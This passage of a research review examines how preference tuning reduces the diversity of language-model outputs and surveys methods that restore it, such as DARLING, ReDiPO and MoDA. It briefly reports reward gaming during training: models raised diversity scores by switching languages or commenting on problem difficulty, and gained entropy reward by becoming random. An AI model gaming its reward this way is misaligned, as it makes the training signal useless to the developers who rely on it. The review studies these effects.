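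Some views should also be rare in a model's answers. If a fifth of the public believes a false claim about a vaccine, a model that matched public opinion would repeat the claim to a fifth of the people who asked. Matching a population would also reproduce its prejudices. A model that matched employers' past hiring decisions would reject some applicants for the same bad reasons the employers did.

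These are strong arguments against copying public opinion into advice. They are weaker for stories, where nobody is wronged if the next user gets a different opening. They also don't justify making a view unavailable, since a historian may need the best case for a theory that everyone has abandoned. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default when a model knows nothing about the user, as long as the user can override it.

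### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether users can still override a model's default after tuning. They trained models to favour one side of a disagreement, then asked them to take the other. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions from opposite ends of one of six scales of cultural values. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Others ask whether to put personal goals or group duties first, or whether to speak up or defer to a leader.

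For each scale, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, for a total of 12 runs per setting. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the rest, which included every question about work or family. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF on Llama 3.1, and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini.

The default test gave the model a question with no hint of which side to take. The steering test described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed the instruction for both sides. The recognition test asked which of the two actions matched a described principle. The researchers also let the models answer in their own words instead of choosing between the two options, and another AI model rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

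The table shows results for Llama 3.1 after SFT and after further training on recognition questions alone. The default starts at 50 per cent because the figures are averages over runs in opposite directions.

| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
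| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Free text: lean to the trained side by default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: how well it follows instructions | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

When given two options, the SFT model picked the side it was trained on, whatever the instruction. It lost much less of its ability to express the opposing view in free text. When told to argue for that view, it scored 5.12, down from 6.28 but still on the requested side of neutral.

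The quick recovery also suggests that SFT had not erased the ability. Dierking and colleagues link the loss of steerability to a loss of recognition, because the two fell and recovered together. They don't claim to have shown that one causes the other, and the wording of the two tests is similar. Before training, the model followed both instructions on more questions than it recognized, so recognition can't be strictly necessary. The scores exclude the roughly 13 per cent of free-text answers after recognition training that were unusable.

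The DPO runs isolate the effect of preference tuning. The model's default position moved almost entirely to the trained side at every setting, but its steerability depended on the strength of the KL penalty. Steerability stayed above 80 per cent with a strong penalty (a beta of 2) and fell below 25 per cent with a weak one (0.05). A model can therefore have a very narrow default and still take other views on request, if training has not moved it too far from the original model.

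The RLHF results are harder to interpret because the two tests disagree about steerability and both have problems. As the penalty weight beta fell from 0.1 to 0.02 (the paper gives the reciprocals), the share of questions on which the model chose the trained side rose from 57 to 90 per cent. A weaker penalty also reduced steerability more in multiple choice, but it reduced it less in free text. There, models trained with a beta of 0.1 ended with a score of 4.31 for following instructions, while those trained with a beta of 0.001 ended at 5.38. The multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of the letters A and B, but these models gave the two letters less than half of the total probability. About a third of the free-text answers were unusable.

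Disagreement among raters made little difference. With the weakest penalty, the model chose the trained side 92 per cent of the time when all the preference labels agreed and 93 per cent when a quarter of them favoured the other side. The theory predicts this amplification of the majority view.

The researchers deliberately trained on one-sided data, whereas ordinary post-training combines many aims, so these figures show what can happen, not how often it does. A smaller test used survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. Before this training, Llama 3.1 gave the liberal group's answer to 82 per cent of the questions and was steerable on only 46 per cent. SFT towards one group lowered the steerable share to 31 per cent, and recognition training raised it to 66 per cent. All the steering used explicit instructions, so the study doesn't show whether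 a few examples in the prompt would have worked as well.

### Distributions a model can describe but not sample

Some prompts specify how likely each answer should be. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for one draw from a stated distribution, such as A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent. They repeated each request 200 times in separate calls.

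A model has no memory of earlier calls, so it can't keep count and make up the proportions. It has to give A a probability of 0.7 every time and let the sampling software supply the chance. GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. In total they tried six distributions with more than one possible outcome, and on every one of them a single option made up over 94 per cent of the answers:

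- On four, including an even split between 1 and 5, the model gave the same answer every time.
- On a three-way split of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the most common answer made up 98 per cent.
- On an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5, it made up 94.3 per cent.

Raising the temperature can't realistically fix this. For the 70–30 request, the model's log-odds in favour of A were 14.75, or about 2.5 million to 1. A 70–30 split has log-odds of 0.85. Temperature divides the log-odds, so producing that split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2. When the prompt didn't mention percentages, the log-odds were only 6.5, so asking for a 70–30 split made the model more likely to choose A.

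The same model could describe the distributions well. Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Across five distributions, single draws had an average error of 0.52. Showing the model 20 example draws in the right proportions barely reduced the error, to 0.50, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it only a little more, to 0.43. Asking for a list of 20 draws in one reply, or for the probabilities themselves, reduced it to 0.03.

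Ten lists for the same distribution had almost the same items in almost the same order, so the lists weren't random either. The model seems to build a sequence with the right proportions, which it can do only when its earlier output is in its context.

In the OLMo 2 family, the average error rose at each stage of training, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RL with verifiable rewards. DPO, the only preference-tuning stage, added about as much error as SFT did. The failure can also occur without preference tuning. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, which its developers describe as having had SFT but no RLHF, had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model.

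Newer models varied widely. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and the most frequent made up 11 per cent of its answers. GPT-5.4 also came close on the 70–30 request, giving the more common answer 77 per cent of the time. Across five newer models and five distributions, the error was above 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases. Both models have since had several successors, so the failure may have shrunk further.

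### Games and poems

A model's failure to pick random numbers does little harm by itself, because a program can generate them. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) looked for tasks where being predictable is a disadvantage. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with versions that had been through SFT, DPO, and a full recipe that adds reinforcement learning after DPO.

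The models played rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek against a program that had access to their move probabilities and always countered the most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds each model won minus the percentage it lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 in rock paper scissors and about 71 in hide and seek.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
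|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| SFT | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| DPO | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| Full recipe | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |

Both SFT and DPO made the models easier to beat, with DPO having the larger effect in rock paper scissors and SFT in hide and seek. An agent that bargains for its user could likewise lose money if the other side can predict its offers. West and Potts add that the weakness may be good for safety, because unpredictable strategies are used in competitive and sometimes deceptive settings.

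They also held small poetry contests. For each of four topics, people compared five four-line poems from each of three 70-billion-parameter models, the base model and two fully trained ones. The base model wrote the poem judged most original in all four contests. The trained models wrote the poem judged most pleasant in all four and the one most preferred in three. Across the poems, preference correlated slightly negatively with originality (−0.08) and positively with pleasantness (0.34).

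If raters elsewhere have the same taste, a reward model fitted to their choices would reward pleasant verse but not originality. Four contests are too few to show that they do, and the comparison covers all of post-training, not just preference tuning. The base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15, though opinions of them seem to have varied widely. One of them, a verse about caffeine and neurotransmitters that rhymes "insane" with "brain", is unusual, but it isn't clear that losing poems like it would matter.

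### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers and market-research firms use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask a survey question, and add up the answers from many such prompts. This works only if the answers vary as real people's do.

Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using 100 descriptions that each gave a person's race, sex, age, education, income and party. They ran some of the pairs of description and question 50 times each, and 57 per cent of those pairs produced the same answer every time. Although a real person might be that consistent, a description with six attributes fits thousands of people who disagree with each other, so the answers to it should vary. The combined answers had an error of 0.46 against the real survey. Matching the descriptions to the people who had answered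 each question did not help, but asking the model once for the whole distribution of answers cut the error to 0.22.

Asking a model to describe the distribution of people's preferences is a better guide than polling simulated people, but the answer may still be wrong. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 American airports. The airports each model ranked highest became stable after a few repetitions. However, different models gave different answers, even within one family, and Llama models of different sizes named the same top five airports in less than 13 per cent of cases. The study didn't check the answers against real travellers, but some must be wrong because they conflict.

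Simulated people can also differ from each other in the wrong ways. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as 9,249 respondents to an American survey on the arts, choosing which of 17 kinds of music they liked. The simulated respondents liked more kinds than the real ones did, and their answers exaggerated the differences in taste between men and women and between racial groups. This is a practical objection to matching the frequencies of groups, because a model asked to answer for a group may caricature it. Developers would have to take the frequencies from real data. The study tested only finished models, so it doesn't show whether the caricature comes from the training text or from later tuning.

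### Disagreement and noise

A model's answers can vary at random without representing people who think differently. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used a test from psychology to distinguish random variation from real differences between people. Each person picks the colour they associate with a word, then does it again later. One person's two picks will differ as much as picks by two different people if everybody shares the same vague associations, but will be closer together if people hold different ones. The score measures how much closer they are, and it averaged 15.8 for human participants.

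When several 7-billion-parameter models each simulated 150 people, none came near the human diversity score. Preference-tuned models scored about 0.5 lower on average than comparable models without that tuning. This effect was statistically clear but small compared with the human score, so preference tuning explains little of the gap between these models and people. Gemma was an exception, since at higher temperatures its preference-tuned model was no less diverse than the one without that tuning.

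A second test used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin to estimate the chance that a population holds more than one concept of each animal or politician. For people, the estimate was 43 per cent for animals and 69 per cent for politicians. Most models were well below the human level, though a few without preference tuning reached it. Preference tuning lowered the estimate by about 8 percentage points. The people that the models simulated often disagreed with each other, but they didn't form groups with a shared view, which suggests the disagreement was noise. Few models reproduced people's greater division over politicians than over animals.

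These comparisons isolate preference tuning better than most, but not completely. Some pairs share a base model but also differ in their SFT data. The only model tuned on human preferences could not be compared because its base model gave too many invalid answers, so the usable pairs reflect preferences supplied by other AI systems. Murthy and colleagues also found that changing the prompt increased diversity more than raising the temperature did. Oddly, unrelated or scrambled text in the prompt increased it more than a description of a person did.

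### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that users who find one model's answers too uniform will gain less variety than they might hope by switching to another company's model. They collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, and compared the replies' embeddings. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

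In the best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their replies appeared to form just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes that description. Rivers appeared in 81 per cent of 750 new replies from 15 models, and the other comparisons included pickpockets, sculptors, glaciers and trains. In 2,150 of the original study's replies, rivers appeared in 90 per cent and weaving in only 3 per cent. The replies contain one dominant idea and many rare ones, which hardly weakens the case that the models are repetitive. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

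Schaeffer and colleagues' stronger objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of replies to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two replies to the same request share a topic and a format, so they would score much higher even if their ideas had nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Nobody collected human answers to the same requests, and people asked for a metaphor about time might well say "river" too. Jiang and colleagues now describe their comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

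Neither study compares models before and after tuning, so the similarity could have several causes. The models were trained on much of the same text, and writers have compared time to a river for centuries. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text generated by other models. Preference tuning could add to the similarity if companies' raters have similar tastes. Comparing base models from different companies with their tuned versions would help to separate these explanations.

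The same project gives some reason to suspect that rewards contribute to the narrowing. It had 25 people judge each reply or pair of replies, and they often disagreed about which of two replies was better. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well where people disagreed, even when the replies were of similar overall quality. Tuning a model on such scores would push it towards one answer where people's tastes differ most.

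### Writing with a model

Uniform output matters more if it makes people's own work more alike. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He had people write essays alone, with help from GPT-3, or with help from InstructGPT, a version OpenAI trained to follow instructions. They then measured how much the wording of the main points overlapped between different people's essays.

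The overlap between essays was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the others, although both models supplied similar amounts of text. Their overlap was about 8 per cent higher than for people writing alone, and the increase varied between topics. The difference between the two models suggests that the cause was post-training rather than AI assistance in general, but it doesn't show whether preference tuning was responsible, and both models are long obsolete.

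Later experiments with people have given mixed results. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that writers who could use AI-generated ideas produced stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were more alike. Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed people ideas from ChatGPT before they thought of their own, and found that seeing many of them made the group's ideas more varied but no better. The effect may depend on whether people adopt a model's suggestion or use it to think of something different. Neither experiment compared a tuned model with its base model, so it is still unknown how much preference tuning contributes to the similarity of people's writing.

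## Training and sampling methods that keep variety

Preference tuning does not have to narrow what a model produces if a tuned model can regain variety while its answers stay as good and as safe. Researchers have tried to restore variety by changing the sampling method, the prompts or the training. Several methods clearly increase the number of different answers, but findings on how well a given method works often differ between papers.

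### Changing how tokens are drawn

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model has three possible next tokens: a common good one, a rarer good one and a mistake.

| Temperature | Common good token | Rarer good token | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
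| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 2 | 69% | 21% | 10% |

At a temperature of 2, the rarer good token is more than twice as likely as before, but the mistake is five times as likely. The effect of temperature on a token depends only on the token's probability, not its quality, and a higher temperature raises the least likely tokens by the largest factor. If a mistake has a probability of 0.1 per cent at each token, a temperature of 1.5 raises that to about 1 per cent. Over a 100-token reply, the chance of no such mistake then falls from 90 to 37 per cent.

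Raising the temperature also does little when one option dominates. If the three probabilities start at 99.99, 0.008 and 0.002 per cent, the most common token still has a 98.7 per cent probability at a temperature of 2. This is why a higher temperature couldn't fix GPT-4o's one-sided answers to the request for a 70–30 split.

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a DPO model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, and it kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 the names varied more, but one of the stories broke down into non-words and fragments of code. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that narrowing persists at high temperatures, and linked part of it to the markers that chat models use to separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

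Another approach is to let a base model write some of the tokens in a tuned model's response. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) tests this on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts. The best version of the method supplied 40 per cent of the best available trade-offs between diversity and quality, compared with 29 per cent for the tuned model alone. The method requires access to both models, which users of closed products rarely have.

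### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling needs only a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who also measured raters' taste for typical text, proposed it as a way around that bias. It works in three steps:

1. The prompt asks for several answers, usually five, each with a probability. It can also ask for unusual answers only, such as those with a probability below 10 per cent.
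2. The model writes all the answers and their probabilities in one reply.
3. The software draws one of the answers, or the user keeps the whole list.

A model asked for five jokes with probabilities can't reply with only the most typical joke, as it can when asked for one. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models mostly answered California or Texas. When they asked for a distribution instead, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text (KL divergence of 0.12).

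On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as an ordinary prompt and raised human ratings by 25.7 per cent. In one comparison, it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more, and the researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Answer quality fell when the prompt asked for too many answers at once.

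Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions. GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the answers when simply asked for all of them, and 87.2 per cent when also asked for probabilities. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved slightly when asked for probabilities, from 92.4 to 93.8 per cent. With the original verbalized sampling prompt, GPT-4o covered only 77.6 per cent, but a plain request in the same position did no better, at 76.3 per cent. The position and wording of the instruction therefore made more difference than the probabilities.

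Prompting also doesn't fully restore variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), instruction-tuned models had much lower semantic diversity than their base versions, whether they were asked for stories directly, after brainstorming, or several at a time. Larger models were generally less varied. This is compatible with the finding that capable models gain more from verbalized sampling, since a model can gain more variety and still end up with less. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* proposes that developers add descriptions of content to the pretraining documents, then preserve the model's spread of descriptions through later training. This method targets narrowing from SFT, not preference tuning.

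Another drawback is that writing five answers to use one takes about five times as much text. If each request produces nearly the same list, as happened when GPT-4o listed random draws, different users will still be choosing from the same few answers.

### Separating entropy from the reference model

Slocum and colleagues change the training objective itself. The KL penalty does two jobs, because it can be split into two terms:

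−β KL(p‖q) = β H(p) + β Σ p(y) log q(y)

The first term rewards entropy, and the second rewards replies that the reference model q finds likely. Ordinary tuning gives both the same strength, beta. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives entropy its own strength, alpha, which changes the optimum to

p\*(y) ∝ q(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

When alpha equals beta, this is the ordinary optimum. A larger alpha weakens the effect of both the reward and the reference model. In the earlier example of raters who split 60 to 40, the odds are 58 to 1 when alpha is 0.1, 7.6 to 1 when it is 0.2, and 1.5 to 1 when it is 1, which matches the raters' split.

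SPL can also make a rare good answer more likely relative to an equally good common one, which changing beta alone can't do. In the earlier example, where the two good answers have probabilities of 60 and 1 per cent, setting beta to 0.1 and alpha to 0.2 lowers the odds between them from 60:1 to 7.7:1.

But flattening also raises the share of bad answers, especially if there are many different ones. If the 39 per cent is a single bad reply, its share at these settings is about 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.003 per cent under ordinary tuning. If it is 390 different bad replies at 0.1 per cent each, their total share is almost 9 per cent.

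SPL in effect applies a temperature of α/β to whole replies instead of single tokens. This keeps replies in the same order of probability, whereas token-by-token temperature can change the order. Suppose 70 per cent of replies start with A and 30 per cent with B, and A has two equally likely endings while B has only one. Each A reply has a probability of 35 per cent, so the B reply is the least likely of the three. A token temperature of 2 raises B to 40 per cent and makes it the most likely. Applying the same temperature to whole replies raises B to only 32 per cent, so it remains the least likely.

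In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of three quality and three diversity measures. When the comparison also included DPO with more careful sampling methods, SPL did best on six. In mathematics, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but on the hardest grade-school problems SPL needed only 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved in 128. Slocum and colleagues report that 30 to 40 per cent of DPO's attempts were duplicates, which partly explains the difference. SPL also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions without lowering accuracy.

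Matching raters exactly was not the best setting. Raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in one of the datasets, and much of that disagreement may be error. If so, amplifying the majority view somewhat helps because individual errors tend to cancel out, as they do in voting.

In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) got less consistent results from SPL. Their method, QEMPO, maximizes entropy while keeping the average reward at least as high as ordinary tuning would. Its optimum is proportional to exp(λ r(y)), where the constant λ sets the quality. This formula doesn't include the reference model, so two equally good answers should become equally likely, however rare one of them was before. It also means that only the reward model separates good text from bad.

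The table shows results after training on fixed preference pairs. Diversity is the average of the scores for wording, meaning and syntax, and an AI judge scored quality out of 10.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B: diversity | Qwen2.5 7B: quality | Llama 3.1 8B: diversity | Llama 3.1 8B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 7.78 | 39.5 | 7.67 |
| Ordinary preference tuning | 37.0 | 7.90 | 38.0 | 7.80 |
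| SPL | 40.8 | 7.82 | 37.2 | 6.71 |
| QEMPO | 38.7 | 7.92 | 39.2 | 7.84 |

SPL produced the most varied outputs on Qwen but reduced both diversity and quality on Llama. QEMPO was more consistent, but its gains were small and fell far short of the equal probabilities its formula implies.

When Pan and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, raising entropy sometimes made the reward fall sharply. If an answer earned no reward, the model could still improve its training score by becoming more random. They fixed this by rewarding entropy only on correct answers.

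### Choosing varied winners

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps DPO's objective but changes how the preference pairs are chosen. The method, DivPO, samples a pool of answers to each prompt and uses a reward model to divide them into better and worse groups. The preferred answer is the most unusual one in the better group, rather than the highest-scoring one, and the rejected answer is the least unusual one in the worse group. The paper reports that DivPO produces more diversity than any baseline at every level of quality.

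However, DivPO can only choose among the answers in its pool. If those answers come from a model whose output has already narrowed, DivPO can't prefer the kinds of answers that are missing.

### Rewarding quality and difference together

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a reinforcement learning method that rewards both variety and quality. It samples eight replies to each prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide which ones mean the same thing. A reply's diversity is the share of the other replies that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity.

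Suppose a model writes four jokes with a quality of 0.9 each, and two of them use the same pun. Each repeated joke differs from two of the other three, so it earns 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, while the other two jokes earn 0.9 each. The average is 0.75, so training makes the repeated pun less likely and the other two jokes more likely. A reward for quality alone would score all four equally and would not discourage the repetition. An off-topic joke with a quality of 0.2 could earn at most 0.2, however original it was. Inverse probability scaling, DRIFT and SibPO also compare outputs for the same prompt or scene.

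The table shows results for two Llama models that had already been post-trained. "Win rate" is the share of replies that an AI judge preferred to a reference reply, and "distinct answers" is the number of different answers among ten replies on NoveltyBench.

| Training | 8B: win rate | 8B: distinct answers | 70B: win rate | 70B: distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
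| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | not given | not given |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING improved quality more than GRPO did, and it did so without reducing variety. This is good evidence that this stage of training does not have to narrow what a model produces. Raising or lowering the temperature did not make the GRPO model match the DARLING model.

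Part of DARLING's advantage comes from another change. Li and colleagues stopped dividing rewards by their standard deviation, a step in GRPO that exaggerates tiny differences between replies of similar quality. On the 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO without the division reached a win rate of 52.6 per cent, so removing it accounts for more than half of DARLING's lead in quality. On its own, removing it accounts for little of the variety, since GRPO without the division still gave only 2.28 distinct answers. But DARLING with the division gave only 3.35, so it needed both changes.

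Some of the more varied answers also ignored part of the user's request. One prompt was a request for a single shop to buy a leather wallet from, with no explanation. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but followed each name with a paragraph of reasons.

The choice of diversity measure matters too. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, the 8-billion-parameter model gave only 3.59 distinct answers. On mathematics problems, the model learned to raise its score by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty. DARLING, using a classifier trained to compare solutions, brought a small Qwen model to 26.9 per cent accuracy on one attempt, compared with 23.4 per cent for GRPO. When one correct answer in 128 attempts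 was enough, the figures were 61.0 and 53.4 per cent. These comparisons used RL with verifiable rewards, not preference tuning.

Rewarding diversity does not guarantee it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) trained a model with GRPO on a reward for the usefulness of a whole set of answers, including how varied they were. The number of distinct answers in ten still fell from 4.33 to 2.65, and the usefulness of the set fell too, although the quality of a single answer rose. Giving diversity more weight made this worse. Team-GRPO, a modified algorithm, used the same reward but optimized the set as a whole, and the model trained with it gave 4.56 distinct answers in ten.

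### Bringing back answers from the base model

DARLING and DivPO normally start from a model's current answers, but much of the variety may have disappeared earlier. In one of the Olmo 3 lines that Karouzos and colleagues studied, almost all of it went during SFT. ReDiPO, from Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, goes back to the base model for the missing answers:

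1. The base model and the finished instruct model each write 16 answers to a prompt.
2. The instruct model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, with orders to keep their content.
3. An AI judge removes unsafe answers, and a reward model removes those that score well below the instruct model's average.
4. Each remaining answer gets a diversity score of one minus its similarity to the closest other answer.
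5. Software pairs answers with similar rewards, marks the more distinctive one as preferred and keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in diversity.
6. The instruct model goes through ordinary DPO on these pairs.

Matching the rewards means that the preference mostly reflects variety, which works against raters' taste for typical text.

The table shows the number of distinct answers in ten on NoveltyBench.

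| Model | Base | Instruct | Further ordinary DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO raised the number by 134, 33 and 44 per cent over the instruct models, closing 55 to 72 per cent of the gap to the base models. Closing the whole gap may not be desirable, because the count includes poor answers. When asked to name a combat sport, the Llama model trained with ordinary DPO answered "One style of combat sports is Boxing" ten times. After ReDiPO, its answers included judo, wrestling and karate.

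ReDiPO mostly preserved the models' other scores. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 4.2 to 2.9 per cent for Qwen, from 10.4 to 8.3 per cent for Olmo and from 22.5 to 19.2 per cent for Llama. These falls are within the margin of error, so there is no sign of harm, but they don't establish that the models became safer. The base models complied with 41 to 55 per cent of the requests, so ReDiPO restored their variety without restoring their high rate of compliance with harmful requests. The clearest decline was in Llama's accuracy in following formatting instructions, which fell from 74 to 68 per cent.

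Some parts of the method mattered more than others in the Olmo run. With pairs chosen at random from the same filtered answers, the count of distinct answers was 5.76, hardly above the instruct model's. Without rewriting, it was 6.64. Removing the quality filter or the limit on reward differences reduced the count by only about 0.2 but slightly lowered several of the quality scores.

Rewriting can also lose the base model's original content. One of the researchers checked 30 rewritten answers per model and judged that Qwen had kept the original topic, at least partly, in only 70 per cent of them. All the models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each result comes from a single training run.

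### Variety only on request

Current methods make a model's responses more varied for everyone, including people who want one dependable answer. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found that every preference-tuning method it tested on a Llama model, including DARLING, also made responses more varied on questions with one well-specified answer.

MoDA, described in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), lets users switch variety on. During training, the same model answers each prompt under six labels, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Each answer receives a diversity reward based on how much it differs from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Without a label, the model is meant to behave as usual.

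The original Qwen3 8B produced about 18 different shades of blue when prompted for one 100 times, and the MoDA version produced 40. On a set of open-ended requests, the average embedding distance between answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Average accuracy without a label over seven benchmarks also rose, from 62.9 to 73.2 per cent, though two benchmarks, on common sense and truthfulness, account for over 80 per cent of the gain.

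The results were weaker elsewhere. When the task was to propose a future scientific paper, diversity hardly rose and quality fell slightly. With written reasoning turned on, answers to NoveltyBench became far more varied, but their quality score dropped from 4.90 to 3.39. *PRISM* (2026) also treats diversity as a setting users can control and uses the more varied attempts to keep later reinforcement learning from narrowing the model.

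A switch of this kind would reduce the conflict between predictability and variety. A helpline could run the model without labels, and a novelist could turn them on. Testers would have to check the model both with and without labels, since a model that refuses a harmful request by default might not refuse it in every role.

### Results that don't agree

Each paper's own method tends to get the best results, and the scores for competing methods depend on who runs them. For example, DivPO's scores differ across the three papers that used it for comparison.

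| Tested by | Starting model | Measure | Before | After DivPO | The testers' own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Distinct answers | 5.28 | 4.34 | 5.49 |
| Samuel and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Distinct answers | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 |
| Samuel and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Distinct answers | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| *Forty Shades of Blue* | Qwen3 8B | Embedding distance | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

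DivPO reduced variety in some tests, preserved it in one and doubled it in another. Training prompts and reward models differed between the papers. Samuel and colleagues also counted an answer as diverse if its tokens were improbable, which rewards odd wording as well as new ideas. The table doesn't compare ReDiPO and DARLING fairly either, because DARLING's training greatly raised the model's quality scores, while ReDiPO was designed only to preserve them.

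DARLING's results also changed when other researchers ran it. *Forty Shades of Blue* found that training Qwen3 8B with DARLING on the same prompts as MoDA made the model somewhat more varied but lowered its average accuracy from 62.9 to 57.9 per cent. With DARLING's own choice of prompts, accuracy hardly changed. The diversity tests put role labels in the prompts, which favours MoDA, the only method trained with them.

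There is less evidence on safety than on quality. ReDiPO's comparison with DDPO, an older method that gives more weight to pairs with an unusual winner, shows why safety needs measuring. After training on story prompts, Qwen3 4B gave more distinct answers with DDPO than with ReDiPO, 6.83 against 5.88. But the DDPO-trained model complied with 29.6 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 7.5 per cent for the ReDiPO-trained model and 4.2 per cent for the original instruct model.

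### Different stories with the same shape

These methods reward variety in wording, probability or embeddings, so they could miss other kinds of sameness. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that stories became less varied in their emotional arc (how the mood rises and falls) and type of opening, even when developers used training methods meant to preserve diversity.

A method that rewards embedding distance would count stories about a lighthouse keeper, an astronaut and a baker as varied, because their embeddings are quite different. All three could still open with the morning light, have a loss as their turning point and end in reconciliation.

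The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. Under DARLING's formula, a diversity bonus could leave such a preference in place. Suppose the reward model gives a story 0.9 if it ends warmly and 0.7 if it ends bleakly. If every story has a different subject, they all get the full diversity score, and the warm endings still score higher. Training would then keep the range of subjects but remove the bleak endings.

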